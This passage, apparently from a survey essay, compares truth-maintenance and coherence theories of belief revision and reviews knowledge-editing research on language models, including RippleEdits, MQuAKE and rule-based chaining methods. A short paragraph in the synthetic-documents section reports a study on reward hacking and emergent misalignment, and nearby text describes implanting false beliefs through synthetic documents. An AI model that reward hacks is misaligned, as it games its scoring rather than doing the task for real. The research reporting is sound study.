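The program also needs outside help when a premise changes. Adding "from London" does not remove "from New York", and the program concludes that Franklin is from the UK only if somebody has recorded a reason linking "from London" to "from the UK". Once the reasons are recorded, updating is fairly fast if none of them depends on the absence of a belief, with time growing at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. If some reasons do depend on the absence of a belief, known methods may take exponential time.

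### Does a belief need a reason?

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to track beliefs in this way. On the foundations view, a person should hold a derived belief only while having a good reason for it. On the coherence view, a person may keep a belief as long as it fits with their other beliefs, wherever it came from. Doyle's program is the usual example of the foundations view, and AGM theory is the usual example of the coherence view.

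The best argument for the coherence view is that people forget where they learned things. Most people who believe that London is in the UK couldn't say who told them, and it would be absurd for them to give up the belief for that reason. The philosopher Gilbert Harman holds that people may continue to accept something unless they have a special reason not to. He also cites experiments in which people kept beliefs after the original evidence for them had been completely discredited. Gärdenfors adds that keeping track of sources takes a great deal of effort and would seldom be worthwhile, because people rarely have to withdraw a justification.

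The best argument for the foundations view comes from cases where a justification fails. Suppose that someone's only reason for believing that Franklin is from the USA is a forged birth certificate. When the person discovers the forgery, the belief still doesn't conflict with anything, so coherence gives no reason to drop it. But the person now has no more evidence for that nationality than for any other. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue more generally that an account of revision must consider the arguments that support beliefs, as well as the beliefs themselves and their logical relations.

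Gärdenfors replied that an entrenchment ordering already contains this information. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that he is wearing it now. If this person stops believing that it is raining, they should also give up the belief that Oscar is wearing his hat when rain is his only reason to wear one, but keep it when he wears one in all weathers. The ordering can represent this difference, because the belief about the hat survives if "it is raining, or Oscar is wearing his hat" is more entrenched than "it is raining, or Oscar is not wearing his hat".

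Doyle objects to defining a reason by what a contraction removes, so that A is a reason for B if giving up A means giving up B as well. He argues that this definition works only when a belief has a single reason. Franklin's city and his presidency each support the belief that he is from the USA. Giving up either one leaves the belief in place, so by this definition neither is a reason for it. The definition therefore fails in exactly the cases where a program needs a record of a second reason.

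Doyle also answers the arguments for coherence. A useful program doesn't have to imitate human forgetfulness. A truth maintenance system can incorporate Harman's conservatism by giving each belief a standing reason that applies until somebody challenges the belief. The argument that tracking reasons takes too much computation is also incomplete, because an ordering that captures all the reasons must change whenever they do, and updating it would probably take at least as much computation as tracking them.

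*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. The choice still matters in practice, because a program needs the information about what supports each belief in a usable form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against equating belief bases with the foundations view and belief sets with coherence. Coherentists say that beliefs support one another, but they hardly mean that "Paris or Rome is the capital of France" helps to justify the belief that Paris is.

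### What a language model keeps

A language model learns to predict both the premises and the conclusions in its training text, but training does not produce a list of reasons for those conclusions. People who write about Franklin D. Roosevelt mention that he was an American president, but they seldom derive his nationality from his home state. So the model probably learned "from the USA" from many sentences that never mention New York.

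This makes the model much like the belief base with the redundant entry. Changing Franklin's city doesn't remove the separately learned fact about his country. The problem is worse than in a real belief base, because nobody can inspect the weights to see which facts the model learned directly and which it would have to infer. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) found evidence for this account. Models often answered questions that require several facts by using a conclusion they had apparently memorised during training, and after an edit the old conclusion interfered with the new one.

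Memorised conclusions can be only part of the explanation. In Li and colleagues' DepEdit test, GPT-2 XL usually failed to give the implications even before the update, although fine-tuning had supplied the premises. Often, then, there was no correct old conclusion to interfere, and the model didn't draw the inference. An edit can therefore fail because the model stored the conclusion separately, which calls for finding and changing the stored answer, or because it never derived the conclusion, which calls for making the model use the new premise.

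A model may also have learned some way of revising its beliefs from text about people revising theirs. But *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* asks why a small amount of fine-tuning on one question and answer should trigger that process. Fine-tuning doesn't present the new fact as evidence, and the usual edit format has no way to withdraw a fact.

Gärdenfors's argument about limited resources also applies here. The paper points out that a model acting as an agent has to divide its computation between keeping its beliefs coherent and pursuing its goals, and that nobody has settled how much computation should go to coherence.

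### Withdrawing evidence in the prompt

Belief revision should be easier in a prompt than in the weights, because the model can read all the evidence. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested whether models can tell when a conclusion still holds after some of its evidence is withdrawn. They gave ten open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, a set of facts and a question. After each model answered, they withdrew part of the evidence and repeated the question, leaving the original text and the model's first answer in the conversation.

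If E₀ is the original evidence and R is the withdrawn part, the correct second answer is whatever follows from the remaining evidence, E₁ = E₀ \ R. Withdrawing a statement doesn't imply that it is false. The correct answer changed in half of the cases, so a model could not do well by always repeating its first answer or always abandoning it.

They used four tasks:

- SimplePriority, which Park and colleagues created, asks which of three candidates to choose. A candidate with priority wins, and otherwise the highest score does. If B has both priority and the highest score, B should still win after losing priority.
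- bAbI asks where a person is. If Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden, withdrawing the first report leaves her in the garden, while withdrawing the second puts her back in the kitchen.
- FOLIO asks whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown, given a set of premises.
- ProofWriter does the same with facts and rules. If Anne is both blue and kind, and people of either sort are quiet, she is still quiet after the withdrawal of "Anne is blue".

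A truth maintenance system could handle SimplePriority with two reasons for choosing B. One depends on B's priority. The other has "B has the highest score" in its list I and "some candidate has priority" in its list O, so it applies once the priority has gone. Here are the average scores of the ten language models, in per cent:

| Task | First answer correct | Should stay, answered directly | Should change, answered directly | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
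|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

On SimplePriority, the models always answered correctly at first, but changed their answer in more than half of the cases where they should have kept it. They seem to have dropped the conclusion because one of the reasons for it was withdrawn. High scores on cases where the answer should change are weak evidence of good revision, because a model can often get them just by changing its first answer. On FOLIO and ProofWriter, the correct new answer in those cases is always "unknown", so a model can get them right by answering "unknown" after any withdrawal.

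The models varied widely around the average of 46.7%. Three kept the right candidate in at most 5.4% of cases, and three did so in at least 89%. Qwen3-32B reached 97.8%, but on FOLIO it kept the right answer in only 40.8% of cases, so doing well on the simple task didn't mean it had a general ability.

FOLIO and ProofWriter are also less clear tests of revision. The models often got the first question wrong, and Park and colleagues scored the second answer whether or not the first was right. Also, not every case includes a second reason to believe the conclusion. In their FOLIO example, the withdrawn premise that Anna is a teacher is irrelevant to the conclusion that Milo the cat is an animal. A model that gives up the conclusion here has made a more basic mistake than overlooking a second reason.

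Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes a brief explanation before its answer, helped on all four tasks. The explanations also show how some errors arose. In one SimplePriority case, candidate S lost priority but still had the highest score, 837. Two Gemma models stated the rule correctly but then chose X because it had "the highest score at 774". They had left S out of the comparison, although it had lost only its priority. In a ProofWriter case, two Qwen models noted that a statement no longer had support but then called it false, when the correct answer was "unknown". In AGM terms, they confused contraction by a belief with revision by its negation.

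Telling the models what to do made little difference. Park and colleagues instructed them, for example, to keep the previous answer if the remaining evidence still supported it. When five of the models answered directly, such instructions raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points on cases where the answer should stay the same. General advice to be careful raised it by 1.4 points.

Fine-tuning the same five models on the correct second answers, separately for each task, worked much better. When the answer should stay the same, average accuracy rose by 44.5 points on SimplePriority, 31.5 on bAbI, 36.1 on FOLIO and 53.2 on ProofWriter. Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 99.8% on SimplePriority. But models trained only on SimplePriority improved by 5.8 points on bAbI, 6.0 on FOLIO and 2.0 on ProofWriter, and Llama-3.1-8B got worse on two of the three.

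Park and colleagues leave open whether the models learned to reassess evidence or picked up regularities in each task. For SimplePriority, it seems more likely that they picked up a regularity. After the withdrawal, the correct answer is always the candidate with the highest score, whether or not the answer has changed. A model can learn to pick the largest number without considering what supported its first answer, and that would not help with Anne or Milo.

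## What have later tests of edited models found?

DepEdit tested small models on facts that the researchers had supplied. Later tests use larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and mostly edit facts that the models learned from their original training text. The edited models usually give the new fact when asked for it directly. Their scores on questions that depend on the new fact range from about 1% to about 90%, and much of the difference comes from what the editor received along with that fact.

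### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits from facts in Wikidata and hand-written rules for 54 relations. In one of their examples, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Six criteria then apply:

- Logical generalization: facts that follow from a rule about the relation should change. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, Prince is Carminowe's.
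- Compositionality I: the model should combine the new fact with what it knows about the new object. The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's.
- Compositionality II: the model should combine the new fact with one that leads to the edited subject. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so Carminowe is now a sibling of its founder.
- Subject aliasing: the new fact should also hold when the question uses Prince's full name.
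- Preservation: if the relation allows several objects, the old ones should stay. Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
- Relation specificity: other facts about the subject should stay. Prince's mother is the same person as before.

Logical generalization and the two kinds of compositionality test what follows from the new fact, while preservation and relation specificity test whether prior knowledge persists. The paper's abstract reports 5,000 edits, but the three subsets add up to 4,000: 2,000 facts that had recently changed in Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about random subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones.

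Cohen and colleagues scored a question only if the model had known the relevant facts before the edit and stated the new fact after it. This rules out two explanations for a wrong answer that complicated the DepEdit results: a failed edit and a missing premise.

They tested MEND, MEMIT and ROME, MEMIT's predecessor, which changes one fact at a time. They also tried leaving the weights alone and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

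| Criterion | ROME: recent | ROME: random | ROME: popular | Prompt: recent | Prompt: random | Prompt: popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 16.7 | 54.3 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 71.1 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | 47.8 | 35.5 | 37.4 | 74.8 | 73.8 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | 50.0 | 49.5 | 16.2 | 85.0 | 80.3 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 93.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
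| Preservation | 97.6 | 17.8 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 59.3 | 38.9 | 20.6 | 77.9 | 69.6 | 78.0 |

With ROME, LLaMA answered at most half of the compositionality questions correctly, although it could state both facts involved. With the new fact in the prompt, it answered between two thirds and 85% correctly. So it could often make the inference, but it made less use of the new fact when ROME had written it into the weights. This is better evidence than DepEdit's comparison with BART, because LLaMA had no special training for the task. The comparison between ROME and prompting is not exact, since Cohen and colleagues selected the questions separately for each method.

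The consequences of an edited fact were especially hard to change when its subject was popular. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more facts connected to them, so an edit has more consequences. Another possible reason is that the model has memorised more conclusions about popular subjects, because its training data contains more text about them.

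The wrong answers suggest that memorised conclusions are only part of the problem. In a sample of 200 failures with ROME on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5% of cases. In 45% it answered with something like "unknown" or "a mystery", and in the rest it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. The edit had often stopped the model from giving the old answer without making it give the right one. The sample came from the whole benchmark, so the share of old answers would probably be higher among questions where the answer should have changed.

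Scores in more recent tests are higher. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested ten editors with 839 edits about popular subjects. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, AlphaEdit achieved 99.2% edit success, 60.5% on logical generalization and 43.2% on a combined reasoning score. Their method, JNO, had the best results on the consequences of edits, with 72.1% on logical generalization and 58.2% on combined reasoning. Its edit success was 96.2%, lower than AlphaEdit's.

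These scores don't show that the models now infer more, because Huang and colleagues gave every editor neighbouring facts along with the requested edit, including some that should change as a result. An editor could therefore do well by writing several connected facts into the model. JNO also refused 3.7% of requested edits because its checks predicted they would go badly. A refused edit violates primacy, so the method sacrifices some primacy for better results on the remaining facts.

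Huang and colleagues also measured the damage to facts that an edit should leave unchanged. Across five editors on GPT-J, the edited model gave the right new answer for 62.5% of the related facts that should change, but lost 64.7% of the neighbouring facts that should not. Locality tests that cover only unrelated subjects can miss this damage, because an edit is most likely to disturb facts close to the one it changes.

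### MQuAKE

Zhong and colleagues published MQuAKE in 2023 to test longer chains of facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, a two-hop question might ask who the prime minister's wife is. The model has to link the office to Sunak, then Sunak to his wife. The current version, as *HyperPatch* (2026) describes it, has 3,000 counterfactual cases, split evenly among two-, three- and four-hop questions. Another 1,868 cases use real changes, and nearly all of their questions have two or three hops.

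For some time, most methods did badly on this test. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) reported that editors that change a model's weights had been unsuccessful on multi-hop questions. Four systems that keep edits in an outside memory had difficulty reaching 20% on three of the benchmark's four subsets.

Some methods now do much better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, compared MEMIT and AlphaEdit with CaKE, which trains on additional multi-hop examples, and with their own method, CODE. CODE starts from an invented story about why the fact changed. A copy of the model reasons with the story in its prompt, and the edited model learns to reason in the same way without it. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the counterfactual cases, in per cent:

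| Method | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Answers that contradict the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | – |
| MEMIT | 31.3 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 26.6–33.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 31.3 | 20.0 | 13.5 | 30.8–44.7 |
| CODE | 75.3 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 4.4–5.8 |
| CODE with multi-hop examples | 77.3 | 74.5 | 83.5 | 1.8–3.6 |
| CaKE | 87.8 | 80.5 | 87.5 | 28.6–45.1 |

The last column bears directly on primacy because it counts cases in which the model states the new fact and then denies it. For example, after an edit with AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then corrected itself to Paris. Some of these contradictions appeared only when the researchers mentioned both the old and the new answer and asked the model to elaborate. CaKE has the best multi-hop scores in the table, but models edited with it often contradict the new fact in this way. After 90 CaKE edits,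 the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 72.0% to 39.4%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that such contradictions are inherent in adding isolated facts. They tested this by making unedited models begin their answers with the new fact, and Qwen then contradicted it in 95.6% of cases. But an unedited model still has all its old knowledge, so one would expect this behavior without any revision. The more useful finding is that the rate fell to 6.6% when the prompt explained why the fact had changed. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* had already pointed out that edit requests lack this kind of context, since they include neither a source nor evidence for the new fact.

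The plausibility of the new fact also strongly affects test results. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, edited Qwen3-32B with two kinds of facts. The realistic facts were changes such as a company appointing a new chief executive, with invented people in the new roles. The counterfactual facts came from MQuAKE and included "The official language of Japan is Swedish". Their own method also uses background stories and trains the model on multi-hop questions that require the new fact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

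| Training | Realistic: new fact | Realistic: multi-hop | Counterfactual: new fact | Counterfactual: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 17.5 | 3.6 | 35.5 | 14.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions | 96.5 | 83.5 | 99.3 | 27.1 |
| Stories and direct questions | 98.2 | 92.0 | 75.5 | 41.8 |
| Stories and multi-hop questions | 98.2 | 94.4 | 72.3 | 43.6 |
| The same, with written reasoning | 100 | 89.8 | 97.9 | 83.0 |

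After fine-tuning on only direct questions, the model correctly answered 83.5% of the multi-hop questions about realistic changes, but only 27.1% of those about counterfactual ones. So the model can often use facts learned by fine-tuning, and much of the difficulty behind the earlier failures seems to come from asking it to accept something that conflicts with what it has already learned. In one case, it recalled that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, but called this information fictional and went back to its earlier belief.

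In the table, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave 96.5% of the realistic new facts when it had to answer at once, but only 17.5% when it reasoned first. A test of edit success that allows only immediate answers can therefore show near-perfect primacy for new facts that the model usually does not give after reasoning.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the multi-hop method scored 89.0% on the counterfactual questions, the highest MQuAKE result among these studies. Gao and colleagues removed invalid edits and questions that the original model couldn't answer, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the CaKE scores. Their model had also been trained to use each new fact in multi-hop questions. After training only on direct questions, without any multi-hop examples, it scored 92.0% on realistic changes, which is better evidence of inference.

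Other variants of MQuAKE are still difficult. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) reports 75.0% accuracy on held-out questions after 100 counterfactual edits to Llama-3.1-8B, but accuracy on questions that the edits should not affect fell to 52.1%. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) tested editing methods on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with new facts given as running text, and none exceeded 10.7% on questions that combined facts.

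### Rules mined from a knowledge graph

RippleEdits depends on hand-written rules, which are slow to produce. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) automated this step. The team looked up the subjects of existing edits in DBpedia, a public knowledge graph, and used a program called AMIE3 to find rules that the facts there tend to follow. A language model then turned the rules and facts into multi-hop questions.

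One study's main finding was a gap of up to 24 percentage points between direct and entailed knowledge. The largest gap was in GPT-2 Large after fine-tuning, which had an F1 score of 24.58 on questions about the edited facts and 0.45 on questions about the entailed ones. F1 measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the expected one. By exact match, the scores were 7.45% and 0.12%.

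The experiment used only models from the GPT-2 family. It provides little evidence about how consequences follow from a successful edit, because most of the edits seem to have failed. When asked about the edited facts from MQuAKE, models edited with fine-tuning or ROME gave no exact matches.

With a third editor, Knowledge Neurons, the gap was reversed, and GPT-2 XL scored 1.34 on direct questions and 14.26 on entailed ones. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues see this as a sign that the method generalizes well, but a model that has hardly learned the new facts can't be deriving much from them. More likely, the edits made no difference to many of the questions. The published examples ask for Carl Sagan's occupation and where he studied, and their expected answers are ordinary facts from DBpedia. The results don't include scores for the unedited models, which would have helped to settle this.

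It is also unclear which mined rules to protect. In the benchmark's main example, an edit makes the actress Valerie Hobson an Australian citizen, and her husband's nationality is expected to change too, because spouses typically share a citizenship. That rule supports a reasonable guess when the husband's nationality is unknown, but it isn't an entailment, so there is good reason not to change his nationality if the model already stores it.

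### A Bayesian standard

An experiment in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* calculates how probable each uncertain consequence of an edit should be. The researchers created an artificial world out of people, places and other entities from Wikidata, and defined five dependencies between properties. For instance, where someone studied makes some occupations more likely than others, and where they were born makes some citizenships more likely.

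They then generated 204 million tokens of text about this world, including some false statements, and trained an 83-million-parameter model only on this text. The model memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts. Because the researchers had generated all the training text, they knew exactly what evidence it contained.

The standard of comparison is a Bayesian model of the same text. For a basic property such as a person's school, it counts the sentences that name each possibility:

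p(school) = (1 + sentences naming that school) / (sum of the same quantity over all schools)

The added 1 keeps every possibility open. For a dependent property such as occupation, the model averages over the schools:

p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) · p(school)

An edit counts as additional sentences, either 1,000 of them or just enough to make the new fact at least 95% probable.

Suppose that 20 sentences say a woman attended school A, none say she attended school B, and 10% of A's graduates and 60% of B's are politicians. Before the edit, the probability that she attended A is 21/22 (about 0.95), and the probability that she is a politician is about 0.12. An edit to school B, counted as 1,000 sentences, raises the probability that she attended B to 1001/1022 (about 0.98) and the probability that she is a politician to 0.59. This update has the same form as Jeffrey's rule, with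 c = 0.98.

The researchers made 5,000 test cases and edited the language model by fine-tuning a small set of added weights. The most informative cases are those in which the edit should change the most probable answer about a dependent property. After these edits, the model always gave the new fact, but its accuracy on the dependent property fell from 97% to 1%, as one would expect if it had kept its old answers. The average difference between its probabilities and the correct ones rose from 0.34 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

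Before the edit, the model's top answer was correct 97% of the time, but its probabilities already differed by 0.34 from the ones the evidence supported. A benchmark that marks answers right or wrong would have missed this difference. So part of the error after the edit was not a failure of revision. The calculation also gives a correct answer when a consequence is only likely, as in the example of the vertebrate that might be venomous.

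The model was also poor at basic logic. Its training text included sentences with "not", "and" and "or", and statements that a claim was true or false. After an edit, it gave a high probability to the new claim but not to the sentence saying that the claim was true. On average, the gap between the two probabilities grew from 0.40 to 0.52. The larger models in the fact-checking test described earlier had a similar problem.

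The second formula in the Bayesian standard assumes that a person's occupation depends only on their school, so it gives no special weight to sentences that directly state this person's occupation. This is correct in the artificial world, because the researchers generated those sentences from the school's typical occupations. In the real world, though, someone who has often read that a woman is a film producer would not normally conclude that she is a politician after learning that she went to a different school. Like Abe in the steel subsidy example, they hold the two beliefs independently. The language model may have memorised occupations in the same way, without learning that they depended on schools.

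### Facts taught through synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning gives a model much more to learn from than a single sentence. Researchers have another language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat a claim as true, then train the first model on them.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to teach Llama 3.3 70B false facts. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used 40,000 documents per fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried AlphaEdit and prompts written to be as convincing as possible. Three tests measured whether the model used the new fact:

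- In practical tasks, it might have to write code for a smart oven.
- Questions about causal implications asked, for example, about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries.
- Rough estimates depended on the fact through several steps. A bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they get.

The documents and the prompts both influenced the model's answers on all three tests, while AlphaEdit mostly didn't. The researchers gave AlphaEdit the same background information, split into single-sentence edits, so its failure wasn't due to a lack of content.

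It is less clear how much the model inferred for itself. The training documents came from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true. That description included some of the fact's implications, so the documents may have contained them too. This explanation is less convincing for remote consequences, such as a false law of gravity affecting the model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

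When Slocum and colleagues told the document-trained models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, the models usually kept their new beliefs. Models that had the new fact only in a prompt often gave it up. Longer reasoning had no consistent effect with Qwen3-32B, unlike in Gao and colleagues' tests of AlphaEdit.

Facts that contradict basic knowledge were the exception. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems but called it an error when asked to find mistakes in a text.

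Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid training a new model for every fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents covering up to 10,000 false facts, each document preceded by a tag stating its fact. They then put new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that followed the new fact without mentioning the tag rose from 9% before training to 86% after. On causal implications and rough estimates, the model did nearly as well as models trained separately on each fact, except for events after its original training data ended. But it was easier to talk out of its beliefs than those models were.

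The 9% understates how well the original model used the facts. When it used one, it almost always said that the fact came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger counted this as a failure because they wanted the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. But a model that reasons correctly from the new information satisfies primacy even if it names the source.

They also asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling the difference, while the model trained with tags kept most of this ability. Ordinary locality tests would probably miss this side effect.

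*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find those flaws. This did not protect the model against emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour that can develop when a model learns to reward hack. A belief taught through documents can therefore fail to affect what a model learns from later training, even when the belief is directly relevant.

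### What the tests have in common

The tests use different standards for what should follow from an edit, and their editors start with different amounts of information.

| Test | Expected consequence | How firmly it follows | What the editor received |
|---|---|---|---|
| RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues | Facts up to two steps away | By hand-written rules | The new fact |
| RippleEdits, Huang and colleagues | The same | By hand-written rules | The new fact and some of its neighbours |
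| MQuAKE, Gao and colleagues | The end of a chain of facts | With certainty, if the other facts stay the same | A story and practice questions |
| Moteu Ngoli and colleagues | Facts linked by mined rules | Often only typically | The new fact |
| *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* | A related property of the same subject | With a calculated probability | The new fact |
| Slocum and colleagues | Actions, explanations and estimates | In the opinion of another language model | Thousands of documents |

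In tests where the edits succeeded, models were consistently much better at stating a new fact than at using it, and locate-then-edit methods were poor at getting them to draw its consequences. Facts presented in a prompt, a story or a large set of documents influence a model's other answers far more than these edits do, although the model may still reject facts that are implausible enough.

It is uncertain how much of this improvement comes from inference, because the stories, practice questions and documents used in training can all contain the consequences that the model is later tested on. A clearer experiment would remove every mention of certain consequences from the training material, check that the model knows the other premises needed to infer them, and then test it on those consequences.

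## Can the consequences be worked out first and then written in?

An edited model often reproduces a new fact without reasoning from it, so several research groups have moved some or all of the reasoning outside the model. A program can derive the consequences when the edit arrives and write them into the model along with the new fact (forward chaining), or it can derive an answer only when somebody asks a question (backward chaining).

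### Forward and backward chaining

Li and colleagues tried both procedures on GPT-2 XL to see how far their editors fell short of perfect inference. The program already had the rule, so the model only had to supply facts. For Franklin, forward chaining works like this:

1. The new fact, "Franklin is from London", matches the first condition of the rule about cities and countries.
2. The program asks the model for the other premise, the country London is in.
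3. If the model answers "UK", the program concludes that Franklin is from the UK and edits both facts into the model.

Backward chaining makes no extra edits. When somebody asks which country Franklin was from, the program asks the model for his city, then for that city's country, and returns the second answer. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Method | New implications given | Other implications unchanged |
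|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 9.7 | 38.4 |
| Fine-tuning, forward chaining | 86.3 | 39.2 |
| Fine-tuning, backward chaining | 76.8 | 38.9 |
| MEMIT alone | 0.7 | 94.2 |
| MEMIT, forward chaining | 22.1 | 81.1 |
| MEMIT, backward chaining | 30.6 | 63.0 |

The fine-tuned model usually had the premises, and a few lines of program logic could combine them. MEMIT had established only 34.1% of the original facts. If its errors were independent, both premises of an implication would be right in about 12% of cases, which is close to the 14.2% of original implications that backward chaining produced. So once a program combines the premises, missing premises seem to explain most of the remaining errors.

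Both procedures made MEMIT's other answers less stable. Forward chaining requires more edits, each of which can change other answers. Backward chaining relies on two answers, so a change in either can change the conclusion. Many of the answers lost this way were already wrong, as explained earlier.

Backward chaining also doesn't change the model's own answer about Franklin's country, so anyone who asks the model without the program may still get "USA". Forward chaining is meant to correct that answer and so bring the model closer to a belief set, which already contains the consequences.

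### Finding the right rule

DepEdit supplied one suitable rule for each set of facts. Cheng, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing*, built a system called RULE-KE that has to find its own. It uses AMIE3 to mine rules from Wikidata and gives each a score α between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to hold. In their example, an edit changes Tom's employer from Amazon to Twitter:

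1. The program compares the edit's relation with every condition of every rule, using the similarity of their vector representations. It accepts a rule if similarity × α is greater than 0.8. Here it finds the rule that if a person works for a company and somebody owns the company, the owner is the person's boss.
2. It looks for Twitter's owner among the other requested edits, and asks a language model only if it finds nothing there.
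3. It adds "Tom's boss is Elon Musk" to the list of edits.

Any editor can then apply the longer list. Checking the other edits first matters for primacy, because one of them might change Twitter's owner.

The search is harder if the edit changes Twitter's owner, because the program then has to work backwards to the people employed there. Cheng and colleagues found that searches in this direction failed more often, mainly because such questions have many correct answers, as with the question of who holds American nationality.

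The tests of RULE-KE used 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and questions built from 17 rules with two conditions each. With one case edited at a time, RULE-KE raised MEMIT's accuracy from 15.1% to 29.1%. PokeMQA, a system that stores edits in an outside memory, improved from 19.8% to 42.2%. With all the edits made at once, MEMIT still scored below 1%. The gains on MQuAKE were smaller. The derived facts made the stored list about 3.9 times as long, which made it harder to retrieve the right entry. Accuracy also fell slightly on questions where no fact had changed.

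Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) also mined Wikidata in *ChainEdit* and found 3,120 candidate rules. They asked a language model to rate each rule as true, usually true, sometimes true, false or uncertain, kept those rated true or usually true, and made a further selection by hand.

Their worked example begins with a model that names Rose as Alice's mother. An edit makes Carol, a man in this example, Alice's father:

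1. The edit triggers the rule that a person's mother is the spouse of the person's father.
2. The program asks the model to complete "The spouse of Carol is", and the model answers "Mary".
3. The program concludes that Alice's mother is Mary.
4. An editor writes both facts into the model as one batch.

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on RippleEdits edits about popular subjects. Each cell gives the percentage without ChainEdit, then with it. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

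| Editor | New fact stated | Logical generalization | Combined reasoning | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.8 → 90.0 | 18.6 → 58.7 | 34.3 → 37.4 | 38.0 → 41.9 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 98.8 → 98.2 | 19.3 → 61.5 | 33.2 → 39.5 | 40.1 → 39.6 |
| LoRA | 100.0 → 99.9 | 23.7 → 65.7 | 41.7 → 51.0 | 45.6 → 48.2 |

Logical generalization improved by about 40 points, mostly because the editor's input included many of the answers. Combined reasoning improved much less. ChainEdit applies its rules to the requested edit but not to the facts it derives, so it doesn't derive what else would follow if Mary were Alice's mother.

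Dong and colleagues also tested whether missing background knowledge explained the low scores without ChainEdit. They put the intermediate fact into the question, so the model only had to recall the edited fact and apply the rule. With MEMIT-Merge alone, logical generalization rose from 19.3% to just 33.1%.

With MEMIT, adding the derived facts made one requested edit in ten fail. MEMIT computes its key at the subject's name, so the edits about Alice's father and mother have almost the same key but need different values. MEMIT-Merge is a variant designed for edits that share a subject.

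Huang and colleagues deal with the clash in their method, JNO, by choosing the values for all the connected edits together. Each edit i has a key kᵢ, a new object oᵢ and a value vᵢ, and W is the weight matrix before the edit. They minimise

Σ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

where α and β are fixed weights. The first term favours values that produce the new objects. The second keeps each value near the old output, and dᵢ makes it stricter when the key resembles that of a fact that should stay the same. The third pulls two values together when their keys are close, because a matrix has to change a great deal to send similar keys to very different values.

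### When a rule holds only usually

Suppose Carol really is Alice's father and Rose is her mother, but Carol married Mary after Alice was born. The edit to Alice's father is correct, and so is the model's answer that Carol's spouse is Mary. ChainEdit still replaces Rose with Mary as Alice's mother, so correcting the father introduces an error about the mother.

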